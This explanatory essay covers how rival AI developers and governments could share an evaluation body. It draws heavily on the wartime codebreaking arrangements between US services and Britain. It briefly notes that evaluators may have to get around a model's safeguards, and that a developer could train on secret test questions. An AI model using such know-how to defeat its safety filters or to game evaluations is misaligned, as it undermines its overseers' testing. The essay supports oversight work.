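# Sharing an AI evaluation body: who controls the tests, who sees the results and who does which work

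## What is divided when several parties share one evaluator

A shared AI evaluator is a body that tests or monitors AI systems for several developers or governments. Its parties are the developers and governments that run it, fund it, supply it or rely on its results. Many of them are rivals, and before they can share anything they have to agree on who picks the tests, who gets access to the models and who reads the findings.

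An AI evaluation is an experiment to learn what a model can do and what harm it might cause. Testers give the model questions or tasks, then record and score what it does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes among the methods capability benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audits and certificates, which check a claim that somebody has already made.

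Testing whether a chatbot would help a biology novice engineer a dangerous pathogen involves three jobs. Someone has to work out how such help could lead to harm and turn that into questions with scorable answers, probably with a virologist's help. Someone has to run the model and get its best effort out of it, which can mean getting around its safeguards. Then someone has to decide whether the score is alarming. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues treat developing, conducting and interpreting a test as separate jobs that different organisations can do. They concede that the jobs are not fully separable, because interpreting a result correctly can require a good deal of knowledge of how the test was developed.

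Developers do much of the evaluation work themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A few outside organisations now work alongside them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

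Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the companies building the most capable models largely dictate what outside evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. Of the enacted American measures the paper surveys, only an Illinois statute requires developers to submit to outside audits, and those begin in 2028.

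### Why rivals would share

Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, and Thurnherr and colleagues add that very few people can build a good biosecurity test. If three companies each want an independent team of virologists, they will be competing for the same people.

Cost is another reason to share an evaluator, because a serious test needs data, experts and computing time, and in some fields hardware. In robotics, *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) predicts hosted services that will run many laboratories' software on one managed set of robots, so that each laboratory doesn't have to build its own.

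Sharing an evaluator also makes scores easier to compare. A model's score depends on the tester's effort and skill, so nobody can compare the scores of two developers who each test their own models in their own way. Using one evaluator with one procedure removes at least that source of difference.

Sharing an evaluator also saves developers some staff time. Each outside evaluation requires staff to negotiate terms, set up secure access and supervise the visitors, and a developer that deals with one evaluator instead of five does this once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the strain on internal capacity as one of the two main obstacles to deeper access, along with security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar point about governments, saying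 that companies also benefited when the British and American institutes agreed to build a common approach to testing, exchange staff and share information.

### Six things to allocate

**Choice of tests** is the core of operational control, which is the power to decide what is tested, when, by whom and in what environment, and to stop a test. Adan and colleagues separate authority over the framework (what counts as harm, which metric and which automatic scorer to use) from authority over content (the tasks and languages that go into a framework someone else has set). A party with authority only over content can write the questions but has no say in what counts as a bad answer.

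**Model access.** Charnock and colleagues sort it into three depths:

- With black-box access the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and the ability to retrain the model on the evaluator's own data.
- White-box access opens up the internal activations and the gradients (the signals that steer training), and lets the evaluator alter the model's internal states.

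Researchers define these labels differently, so two parties could sign a contract for "grey-box access" and mean different things by it. Brundage and colleagues count the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. Brundage and colleagues also move custom retraining into a separate category, "outside-the-box", together with source code and training data.

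Besides depth of access, Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to test it as separate allowances. Time is often the tighter of the two. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

**Custody of tools and held-out test sets.** A held-out test set is a set of questions that the evaluator keeps secret so that nobody trains a model on them. Secrecy is hard to maintain when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the questions have to be sent to those servers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. Somebody therefore has to store the questions, replace them on a schedule and decide what happens after a leak.

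An evaluation produces findings, and its method is the technique, tool or test set used to produce them. Control of a good secret test matters for longer than any single finding, because a finding describes one version of one model and becomes outdated when the developer updates it, while the test also works on the next model and on a rival's. Agreements often share findings and methods on different terms. For example, a party may share its conclusions freely but keep its test questions secret.

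**Dissemination rights** determine who receives a finding and who may pass it on. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiers of access. The tested company and the body that licenses evaluators would get the full report. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies would get anonymous patterns across many tests, and the public would get a structured statement of scope, result and limits. Many sharing agreements add a third-party rule, under which material goes to outsiders only if the party that supplied it, or every party, consents.

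Parties can divide the work by subject or by stage, with one party building a test and another running it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers are best placed to run tests that need deep access, and might run the most critical ones on behalf of institutes elsewhere.

**The power to act on a finding**, such as by delaying a release, demanding a fix or alerting a government, need not belong to the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators issue findings but have lawmakers decide which risks call for intervention. This power can be useless if findings come too late. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to a model before release, so their evidence arrived after the release decision it might have changed.

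An invented example shows how separate the six can be. Three rival developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, pay one evaluator to test whether their models can break into computer networks.

| What the parties allocate | Who holds it in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Alder, which chairs the test committee |
| Model access | The evaluator, through black-box queries for two weeks |
| Custody of the held-out test set | Birch, whose security staff wrote it |
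| Dissemination rights | Each developer sees its own results in full and only a pass or fail for the others |
| Division of work | Birch builds the tests; the evaluator runs and scores them |
| Power to act | Each developer, for its own models |

The evaluator finds that Cedar's unreleased model breaks into the practice network in a third of its attempts. Alder picked the test and learns one word, "fail". Birch wrote the tasks but cannot read the transcripts, so it will never know whether a badly written task inflated the number. The evaluator has seen everything and can neither hold up the release nor call a ministry. Cedar can do both, or do nothing, though it has no vote on what the evaluator tests next. (Birch has a further advantage that the table hides: it could train its own model on the questions.)

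Real arrangements are divided in similar ways. In a joint exercise of national institutes in July 2025, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the scoring used the lead institutes' instruments. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model, and they could not tell from the documents whether Kenya chose that role.

### Two fears that pull against each other

Developers fear that an evaluator will leak sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that notes on how to defeat a safety filter would be useful to an attacker. Sharing an evaluator adds another risk, because an evaluator that reviews several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even if no documents change hands, a tester who has watched one company solve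 a problem will ask better questions at the next.

The other parties fear that the developer shapes the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators depend on a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The company can also influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, already recorded that commenters saw lack of access to data, code and models as one of the main barriers to holding developers accountable.

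Protecting secrets can conflict with evaluating a system thoroughly and reporting the results. A confidentiality agreement that protects a trade secret can also hide an embarrassing score. A short access window limits both what can leak and what the evaluator can find. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with standing access close to an employee's, see more and so could also leak more.

Technical fixes help a little. Charnock and colleagues favour interfaces that let an evaluator probe a model's internals while the model stays on the developer's servers, and they think safeguards from other industries can probably contain the risk of leaks. They may be right about theft, but the developer would still control access. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbiter to rule on disputed requests for access. They also want evaluators to be able to report that missing information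 prevented a conclusion, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it.

Giving the job to a government shifts the second fear to the government instead of removing it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

### Duplication and replication

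Repeated work is duplication if it adds nothing and replication if it independently checks a result. Both appear in a budget as two teams with two computing bills for the same question, so someone told to cut waste will be tempted to cut either.

Paying a second team to test a model reduces risk less when its test shares faults with the first team's. Suppose each team's test misses a dangerous capability one time in five. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second team reruns the first team's test with the same fault in the scoring software, and that fault causes every miss, both still miss it one time in five, so the extra spending hasn't reduced the risk. Most real pairs of tests probably fall between these cases. If a common fault causes half of each team's misses, both teams miss the capability about 11% of the time, so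 doubling the budget cuts the risk by less than half.

The second run is worth paying for because it is independent, with different staff using different tools and not seeing the earlier answer. It must also use the same model. Charnock and colleagues stress that replication depends on stable access to one version, even after the developer has replaced it, because a rerun on an updated model measures something else.

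Kalkar and colleagues want clear responsibilities so that institutions avoid unnecessary duplication, but Thurnherr and colleagues want several independent actors to replicate tests while the science is young. A single shared evaluator serves the first aim well and can defeat the second, because it has one set of habits and blind spots. Pooling evaluators further would not ease a worry that Kalkar and colleagues also relay, that evaluators and company staff already move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk.

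### Three forms of sharing

Parties share an evaluator most closely when they own it together. The members write its rules, pay for it and usually keep residual control, the right to decide anything their agreement doesn't cover. Such a body can compare all its members' models on one scale, but its owners are also the companies it tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, it would launch without government oversight.

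Developers need to agree on much less when they each hire the same contractor, such as METR or Apollo Research. Each developer signs its own contract and need not know what the others signed. Because the contracts are separate, no developer has to negotiate with a rival, but none can insist that the evaluator test every client equally hard or publish the results side by side. The clients share the evaluator's staff and expertise, but their findings may never be brought together.

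In a network of national bodies, each institute keeps its own staff, budget and legal duties, and the members agree on particular joint projects. The main example is the group of AI safety institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members can check one another's results in a way that a single body cannot, as long as more than one of them runs the models.

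Few truly joint AI evaluators exist yet. The developers' body is still only planned, the contractors work under separate agreements, and Adan and colleagues found only three published joint tests by the national institutes, the latest from July 2025. Much of the evidence on how rivals and allies divide such work therefore comes from older institutions, especially twentieth-century codebreaking services and arms inspectorates.

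## How wartime codebreaking was divided between services and allies

Codebreaking in the 1940s involved several jobs. Operators at listening stations copied down foreign radio messages, cryptanalysts worked out the cipher, linguists translated the text, and officers took the translations to the few people allowed to read them. The American Army, the American Navy and the British each had staff for all of these jobs, and they often worked on the same messages. They had to settle who would work on what, who would learn the others' techniques and who would see the results.

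*A History of U.S. Communications Intelligence during World War II* (Benson, 1997), written for the US National Security Agency, gives an official account of how the services and allies divided codebreaking. Benson drafted it in 1975 and 1976, before he could use some of the Navy's records, so its coverage of the Navy may be less complete.

### Odd days and even days

By the summer of 1940 the Army's Signal Intelligence Service and the Navy's codebreaking section, OP-20-G, were both intercepting foreign diplomatic messages. Their chiefs agreed that the Army would attack the ciphers of foreign armies and the Navy those of foreign navies, but they could not agree on who would attack diplomatic ciphers. American stations could rarely hear the low-powered transmitters of distant foreign army units, so without diplomatic messages the Army's codebreakers would have had almost nothing to work on.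 The two services had quarrelled over diplomatic messages before. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, an earlier division of targets almost collapsed within days because the State Department objected to the Army collecting diplomatic traffic.

Commander Laurance Safford, who ran OP-20-G, sent his superior three plans in order of preference. His first choice was to divide the deciphering by country, with the Navy taking Japan and Russia and the Army taking Germany, Italy and Latin America. If the Army refused, he proposed giving it all the Japanese diplomatic ciphers. As a last resort, the two services could divide Japan's ciphers by type, with the Army taking the machine ciphers and the Navy the rest.

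General Joseph Mauborgne, the Army's chief signal officer, preferred to divide the listening by which foreign station was transmitting. A joint committee largely adopted his plan, and both services approved it on 3 October 1940. Each service took sole charge of particular radio circuits, which Benson says removed nearly all the duplicated listening, though they deliberately kept some circuits under joint coverage. The agreement did little to divide the deciphering and translating. It assigned Russian messages to the Navy and Mexican ones to the Army, but left out Japanese ones.

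Japanese messages were the most sought after, because the Army had just broken Purple, the machine cipher that Japan used for its highest-level diplomatic messages. Japan had introduced Purple in February 1939, and the Army team under William Friedman needed about eighteen months to solve it (Parker, 1994, *Pearl Harbor Revisited*). The services had an unwritten agreement that the Army would decode and translate Japanese diplomatic messages on even days of the month and the Navy on odd days.

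Nobody knows exactly when the services made this deal. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2023) dates it to 3 October 1940, but the agreement from that day does not mention it. Safford recalled in 1946 that the services had decided on it in August 1940. Benson doubts this and thinks they made the deal between the October agreement and the end of the year.

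The services also had to clarify the rule, since a message might leave Tokyo on an odd day and reach Washington on an even one. They agreed to use the date in the Japanese sender's own numbering system. Dividing messages by that date suited the cipher, because Purple's settings changed from day to day and a team that had recovered one day's settings could read the rest of that day's messages.

Splitting the work by date divides credit fairly. If the services had split it by country or by cipher, one of them would have controlled the most valuable source in Washington and the other would have had to ask for it. Dates gave each service about half the work. In 1941 the Navy had 186 days and the Army 179, because seven months have a 31st. Nobody had to guess in advance which messages would matter, and neither service could shift the split in its own favour.

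The same rule provides poor continuity. Suppose Tokyo sends its ambassador instructions on the 3rd, he reports back on the 4th, and Tokyo answers on the 5th. The Navy translates the instructions and the answer, while the Army translates the report. Each translator keeps finding references to a message that someone else handled. If they translate the same phrase differently, a reader may mistake the difference for a change in Japan's position. Both services also need a complete team, including Japanese linguists, who were very scarce. If a flood of messages arrives on an odd day, the rule assigns all of them to the Navy.

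The services reduced the damage by sharing their method. The Navy helped build copies of the Purple machine, and the Army gave the Navy some to use in Washington and the Philippines. Either service could therefore read any day's messages if it had the staff.

The Navy was short of staff. In November and early December 1941, Japanese diplomatic traffic took up 30% of its interception and direction-finding effort, 12% of its deciphering and half of its Japanese translation, according to a Navy account published by Station HYPO (2025), a website on naval codebreaking. The account treats diplomatic work as a distraction from the Navy's proper military job. The figures support that view, but the account adds that the Navy had too few translators even for Japanese naval messages.

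The shortage of linguists may have done harm. Between late November and 6 December, Japanese agents in Hawaii and their superiors in Tokyo exchanged several messages that gave fairly strong signs of danger to Hawaii. Benson reports that OP-20-G had not translated the most important of them when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Dividing messages by date does not fully explain the delay, because a service short of linguists will have a backlog under any rule. None of the messages that either service read named Hawaii as the target. But a single team with all the linguists could at least have put the urgent messages first, whatever their date.

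### Taking turns at the White House

The Army and Navy had rules about who could read the results of codebreaking before they had rules about the work itself. In December 1939 they agreed that each would handle its own results but would coordinate with the other before passing on anything they had produced jointly or anything going outside the two services. A new agreement in January 1941 took the form of a chart that accounted for every copy of a translated message, including when to destroy it, and listed the president's military aide among the recipients.

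During 1941 the services also took monthly turns supplying the White House with decoded messages, as officers who handled them later told the Pearl Harbor inquiries. The Army stopped its deliveries for part of the year because it was worried about security at the White House. In November, an Army month, Roosevelt asked for the messages through his naval aide, and the Navy then took over all White House deliveries. Like the odd and even days, the rota had shared the credit evenly, but it left Roosevelt dependent on whichever service was on duty, and that service could cut him off without the other stepping in.

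Nobody did much to explain a message once it had arrived. Colonel Rufus Bratton of Army intelligence read every translation himself and took them to a small group of readers. Benson found no written analyses or special reports from this period, and Bratton's office destroyed the spare copies. So the readers had to remember what Tokyo had said the week before, including anything the other service had translated. In 1942 the Army set up a Special Branch to study the translations and write a daily summary for a wider list of officials.

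### Dividing the work by type in 1942

The Army and Navy were still dividing diplomatic messages by odd and even days in June 1942, when Commander John Redman, who had replaced Safford, proposed that the Navy give them up. He thought the old procedure inefficient. The Navy had more Japanese naval traffic than it could handle, and the 38 people working on diplomatic messages could help with that. The Army had little else to do and was glad to take the work. According to the account published by Station HYPO, Japan's diplomatic messages had also become far fewer and less important after Pearl Harbor.

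On 30 June a committee of the Army, the Navy and the FBI divided all the codebreaking by type of traffic:

| Type of traffic | Who would solve it |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic | Army |
| Enemy armies, and army weather reports | Army |
| Enemy navies, and naval weather reports | Navy |
| Secret agents' radio in the Western Hemisphere | FBI and Navy |
| Secret agents' radio elsewhere | Navy |
| Domestic crime, voice broadcasts and messages hidden in ordinary text | FBI |
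| Commercial codes | Left for the committee to assign later |

The Army could now follow a diplomatic conversation from beginning to end. Although the Navy no longer had any part in producing the results, under Redman's proposal it would still receive them in full, circulate them among its own officers and deliver them to the president.

Redman had wanted the right to return to diplomatic work at any time, especially at the end of the war. Benson found no agreement on when, or whether, the Navy could resume this work. The Navy had already given the Army its diplomatic records for safekeeping. A year later Commander Joseph Wenger, who said that the handover had been his idea and not necessarily permanent, raised the subject with the Army's Colonel Harold Doud. Doud replied that the Army still regarded diplomatic traffic as its "bread and butter", and the Navy seems to have dropped the matter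 for the time being.

The committee's worst decision was to assign agents' radio traffic in the Western Hemisphere to both the FBI and the Navy. Nobody said which agency would solve which ciphers. At a stormy meeting in August 1942, they agreed that each would keep the ciphers it had already solved and consult the other before starting on a new one. The FBI promised a list of the ciphers it had solved but never supplied it. The two agencies did divide commercial codes by country, with the Navy taking the enciphered codes of Japan, Germany and Italy, and the FBI taking those of Spain, France and Portugal.

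Relations between the Navy and the FBI grew so bad that the two almost stopped cooperating. Benson calls their antagonism shameful but also says that the Allies generally intercepted and read the German agents' messages, helped by disorder on the German side. An operation can therefore succeed despite a bad allocation rule, at least against a weak opponent.

William Donovan, who ran the new American espionage service, the OSS, fared worse than the FBI. In July 1942 Roosevelt ordered several other agencies, including the OSS, to close their codebreaking units. Donovan complied without first getting a written right to anyone else's intelligence, because he assumed that the armed forces would send him the messages they decoded. But the committee had not put the OSS on its list of recipients. He protested in October. The Joint Chiefs replied in January that existing procedures allowed him whatever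 information he needed, but as late as 1945 the OSS in Europe could not see the most secret material.

### What the Navy could bargain with and the Army could not

The Americans' dealings with Britain centred on Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encipher their radio messages. Britain's codebreaking organisation, the Government Code and Cipher School, was reading many of those messages at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London.

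The Army had wanted a trade with Britain since 1940. In September of that year General George Strong cabled from London to ask whether Washington would exchange everything it knew about German, Italian and Japanese codes. The Navy later complained that he had acted alone. Benson thinks he probably had, but that he was following a policy the Army liked. The Navy also objected to the trade itself, reasonably, because Britain had not yet offered anything as valuable as Purple.

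Early in 1941 two US Army and two US Navy officers took a Purple machine to Bletchley Park and stayed for ten weeks. The British told them about many other ciphers and finally about Enigma, but did not let them take notes on it and gave them too little detail to repeat the work at home. The Americans had in effect handed over a working method and received only a description of the one used on Enigma, though they seemed content at the time.

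The two American services then took different approaches. The Navy's stations on the East Coast could pick up German submarines' radio signals, and in 1942 OP-20-G began its own attack on the submarines' Enigma messages and started building bombes, the machines that searched for Enigma's settings. Britain had been unable to read the submarine traffic since January. Commander Edward Travis of the Government Code and Cipher School came to Washington in September to negotiate, after learning that the Americans were starting on the traffic themselves.

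The result was the Holden Agreement of 2 October 1942, named after Captain Carl Holden, the US Navy's director of communications. Britain agreed to stop trying to break Japanese naval codes at its station in East Africa, though the station could go on reading messages with solutions supplied by others. A joint unit in Melbourne came under American control. The US Navy would send Britain raw Japanese messages and the American solutions, and warn Britain of Japanese moves in the Indian Ocean. The two sides would work together on German naval ciphers.

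Frank Birch, who worked on naval codes at Bletchley Park, disliked the outcome because the Royal Navy's Eastern Fleet now seemed to depend on Americans for its intelligence. His complaint is fair, because Britain had avoided duplicating work by giving up the ability to check or replace what the Americans sent.

The Army had much less to bargain with. Major Solomon Kullback, head of its German section, visited Bletchley Park in the summer of 1942 and reported that the Army could not intercept much of the German military Enigma traffic. It also lacked the background, experience and machinery to solve it. That July Roosevelt asked General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, whether the two armies were sharing their cipher work as closely as the two navies. Marshall asked Strong, now head of Army intelligence, and then told the president that the exchange was satisfactory. Benson calls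 this a missed opportunity to tell Roosevelt that the Army was not receiving Britain's best material, or enough about Enigma to begin its own work.

Late in 1942 the War Department, no longer satisfied, demanded full access to Enigma, "both means of production and finished product" in Benson's words, and argued fiercely with Field Marshal Sir John Dill, Britain's military representative in Washington. The Army wanted to learn how to solve the cipher itself, so summaries would not have been enough.

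The British objections survive in an appendix to the agreement that ended the dispute, which the U.S. War Department (1943) kept with its own covering memorandum. Britain argued that solving Enigma in two places was unnecessary and impracticable, because the work needed so many people and a second site would unavoidably put the source at greater risk. The risk was serious, because if Germany had guessed that anybody was reading Enigma, it could have changed its ciphers and cut off the Allies' intelligence on every front at once. But the argument also suited Britain. Its codebreakers had been urging the Americans since 1941 to concentrate on Japan, and if the American Army had done so, it would have continued to depend on Bletchley Park for intelligence on Germany.

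### The 1943 agreement on Enigma

The copy in O'Reilly's *Agreement between the War Department and G.C.&C.S* is dated 17 May 1943. Strong recommended the text to his superiors on 10 June and the War Department approved it on 15 June, so historians give the agreement different dates. Travis signed for Britain.

**Main responsibility by enemy.** The United States took the main responsibility for reading the codes of Japan's army and air forces, and Britain did the same for Germany and Italy. Each promised to tell the other everything about how it intercepted and solved the signals, including those of the enemy's secret services. This division kept each enemy's messages with one team, unlike the split by date in Washington. The responsibility was not exclusive, so the other ally could also take part. The agreement did not cover diplomatic messages, which the two sides left for later talks.

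**American staff in Britain.** An American party would go to Britain to solve Enigma settings independently, using British machines and instruction. The two sides would coordinate to avoid working on the same settings. The Americans would pass their results to Bletchley Park for correction, translation and distribution, but could do as much of this themselves as they wished. Research into new methods of attack would take place in Washington.

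Once an American had worked on solving Enigma in Britain, the Army could transfer that person elsewhere only for very urgent reasons. Britain wanted to prevent the same kind of leak of know-how that AI developers fear from a shared evaluator.

**Choosing the messages.** American liaison officers at Bletchley Park would examine the messages and summaries and pick out those that Washington or American commanders should have. The agreement gave them access to every deciphered message, so they did not have to rely on a British selection. This was probably the War Department's biggest gain, because a party that receives only what its partner chooses to send cannot tell what is missing.

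Britain kept control over delivery. Messages travelled to Washington over British channels, and special British units took them to commanders in the field. If the commander was American, an American officer trained at Bletchley Park would join the unit. The director of the Government Code and Cipher School made the final decision on what went to commanders in chief. Another clause promised those commanders all the intelligence they needed for their operations, but only the director could settle a dispute about what they needed.

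**Limits on acting.** The Americans also accepted Britain's security rules for Ultra, the name for intelligence from the enemy's most difficult ciphers. The rules, which the U.S. War Department attached in full, reached a long way into a general's freedom to fight:

- Normally only the commander of an army or air force could read Ultra, along with a personal representative and the senior intelligence and operations officers, and they had to burn each message after acting on it.
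- A commander who wanted subordinates to act on it had to rewrite the information as an ordinary order that left out the exact time, date and place of the enemy's plans.
- Nobody could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed until aircraft or ground troops had also scouted it, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack.
- A passing tactical advantage was not a good enough reason to put the source at risk.

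Obeying any of these rules could make a commander miss a chance to strike, while the benefit went to everyone who used Ultra. That is presumably why the rules made each commander in chief personally responsible for obeying them. Neither ally could change the rules without the other's consent.

Benson concludes that the British monopoly on Enigma ended and a full partnership began. That slightly overstates the agreement, which left Britain with most of the machinery and the final say on delivery. Strong more modestly told his superiors that the agreement met the Army's immediate needs and would give it the experience to become independent later. The Army accepted British control for the time being in return for that experience.

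### The American section in Hut 3

Hut 3 was the part of Bletchley Park that translated deciphered German army and air force messages and turned them into reports. Telford Taylor, a lawyer from the Army's Special Branch, led its American section, 3-US. His officers did the selecting that the agreement had provided for, reading the deciphered messages and the British reports and sending Washington what would be useful there. Their position was much like that of an evaluator embedded at an AI company.

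Selecting reports took judgement, because a report that meant little by itself could matter to an analyst in Washington who was following one German division, and the British staff who had written it could not be expected to know that. Information about the strength and location of German units went through separate American liaison officers at the War Office and the Air Ministry in London, so it did not depend on the section.

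By 1944 the Americans had moved beyond selecting messages, and some worked shifts alongside the British in Hut 3, translating messages and helping to write the reports. Others trained there and then went to American headquarters in Europe, where they briefed commanders on Ultra and watched how they used it. The agreement had provided for the officers sent to headquarters, but the mixed shifts owed more to the trust that developed as people worked in the same rooms. In Washington, the Special Branch grew from 39 people in early 1943 to 382 in June 1944. Benson attributes this growth mainly to the Army's success with Japanese codes and partly to access to Enigma.

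Britain and the United States continued the arrangement after the war, signing a peacetime agreement in March 1946 that NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* describes as a reaffirmation of their wartime cooperation.

### Central Bureau in Brisbane

In April 1942, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in Australia put Americans and Australians into one codebreaking unit, Central Bureau, rather than dividing the work between national organisations. MacArthur's signal officer, General Spencer Akin, was its director. Three deputies, one each from the US Army, the Australian army and the Australian air force, ran it from day to day, and staff of different nations worked together in its branches. Australians did all the interception until late 1942 because the American radio company was slow to arrive.

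MacArthur's intelligence staff received the results directly, with no liaison officers or foreign director in between. After the war the three deputies credited their success to controlling both the listening stations and the codebreakers, which let the people solving a cipher decide which signals to collect. They were praising their own work, but the argument is sound, because a listening station under someone else's control may copy the wrong signals.

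Central Bureau, in Brisbane, clashed with organisations outside its theatre. In February 1943 the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Washington argued that it was absurd to expect one local commander to solve ciphers that were defeating its own much larger staff. It wanted control of all the Army's codebreakers, and it predicted that Central Bureau would never read the Japanese army's high command ciphers. About six weeks later the Army first broke a high-level enemy military code, which the Japanese army used for water transport. Codebreakers in Washington, Brisbane and a British centre in India seem to have solved it at the same time.

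The three solutions of one code look like duplicated work, though they may also have served as a check or brought the answer sooner. Benson's account does not show which. By September 1943 Brisbane was complaining that Washington was repeating its work and had taken the most productive tasks for itself. By the end of the year five organisations were working on Japanese army codes with little coordination. A conference in March 1944 finally gave Washington the job of coordinating codebreaking on high-level systems and assigning interception. MacArthur still had his combined unit, but it could no longer choose its work freely.

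The bureau cooperated no better with the American naval codebreakers in Melbourne, although they were in the same country and also reported to MacArthur. Major A. W. Sandford, the senior Australian army officer at Central Bureau, said that his side had shared its results freely until early 1943 and stopped because the Navy gave nothing back. Commander Rudolph Fabian, who ran the Melbourne unit, said that Central Bureau had nothing to offer and that its security was a "menace". Benson found no significant cooperation between the two units until almost the end of the war, and suspects that personalities and competition were partly to blame. MacArthur went on receiving their reports separately and told a War Department officer that he did not care where his intelligence came from, so long as he got it.

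## The 1946 British–American agreement and its 1948 revision

The wartime agreements divided the work by enemy, and by September 1945 the enemies had surrendered. Britain and the United States still wanted to work together to read other countries' messages, but neither knew whose messages would matter next. On 5 March 1946 they signed a peacetime agreement, later known as the UKUSA Agreement.

The parties were two boards that supervised the codebreaking agencies. The London Signal Intelligence Board represented the Foreign Office and the three service ministries, and an American board represented the State, War and Navy Departments.

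On 1 November 1945, four months before they signed the agreement, the boards approved a draft of twelve short clauses that contained most of the final wording. The draft survives as NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). Officials changed as little as they could when they redrafted the agreement in the mid-1950s, and the main clauses in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) are almost the same as in 1945.

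### What each side had to hand over

The boards agreed to exchange the products of six operations:

1. collecting foreign messages, or "traffic";
2. acquiring foreign communication documents and equipment;
3. traffic analysis, which means studying who is signalling to whom without reading the messages;
4. cryptanalysis, the solving of codes and ciphers;
5. deciphering and translating the messages;
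6. learning how foreign communications are organised and run.

The list covers the work from interception to translation, so each side could check the other's translations against the original messages. An AI evaluator could let its parties make the same kind of check by giving them test transcripts along with the scores.

The twelve clauses of the draft contain no promise by the partners not to spy on one another, although Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes the agreement as a deal to that effect. The clauses define foreign countries to exclude the United States, Britain and the rest of the British Empire and Commonwealth. This definition keeps the partners' own messages out of the exchange but does not forbid anyone to intercept them.

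Appendices to the agreement set out how the exchange would work, and NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British COMINT Agreement* prints the 1946 and 1948 versions side by side. Both versions required each party to send the other all its raw traffic, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request". If each side had been required to ask, it could not have requested material it did not know existed. Each also had to report its activities, priorities and facilities, which would help the other notice if material it should have been receiving stopped arriving.

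According to draft appendices of February 1946 in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), neither party had to reveal where or how it had collected its raw traffic. This limit on the duty protected sources.

### Different terms for findings and methods

Paragraph 3 of the agreement dealt with products and paragraph 4 with the methods behind them. Both paragraphs made unrestricted exchange the default but handled exceptions differently. The parties said they would keep exceptions to an absolute minimum.

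Under paragraph 3(b), a party could keep a product out of the exchange only if it asked to and the other party agreed. Under paragraph 4(b), a party could decide alone to withhold a method whenever its "special interests" required it. It had to notify the other party and describe the method well enough to convey its significance, but it judged for itself whether the description was adequate.

Suppose Britain uses a new machine to solve a third country's diplomatic cipher. Britain must share the translations unless the United States agrees to let it withhold them. It can withhold the machine without American consent, in which case the United States can only read Britain's description of the machine and object. The United States would then have the intelligence but would depend on Britain to keep producing it.

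The two sides argued over these exceptions at the meeting on 1 November, recorded in NSA's *Minutes of the Joint Meeting of Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board* (1945). Sir Edward Travis, who had signed the wartime Enigma agreement, had come to Washington with authority to arrange complete collaboration. He said that any exception would make the partners suspicious of each other and their work less efficient. Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, who chaired the American board, replied that the British could not expect a complete exchange in every operation and that both sides would have to make concessions. Travis accepted the exceptions but said he would have to refer them to London.

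Captain Joseph Wenger of the US Navy had wanted stronger protection for methods. He thought the duty to exchange cryptanalysis should generally cover only results from current problems, and that a party should not need anyone's agreement to withhold a technique. He proposed defining the product of cryptanalysis as recovered codes and ciphers. General Preston Corderman of the Army doubted that such a narrow definition would work, because technicians would also regard new methods as by-products of cryptanalysis. In the end they left the term undefined and relied on paragraph 4(b) to protect methods.

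Corderman also suggested loosening paragraph 3(b) so that a party would only have to notify the other before excluding a product, because the two might not always agree. Colonel Thomas Ervin of Army intelligence preferred to require agreement, since this would push the parties to settle their differences, and the meeting sided with him. Under Corderman's wording, either partner could have left the exchange one subject at a time without breaking any rule.

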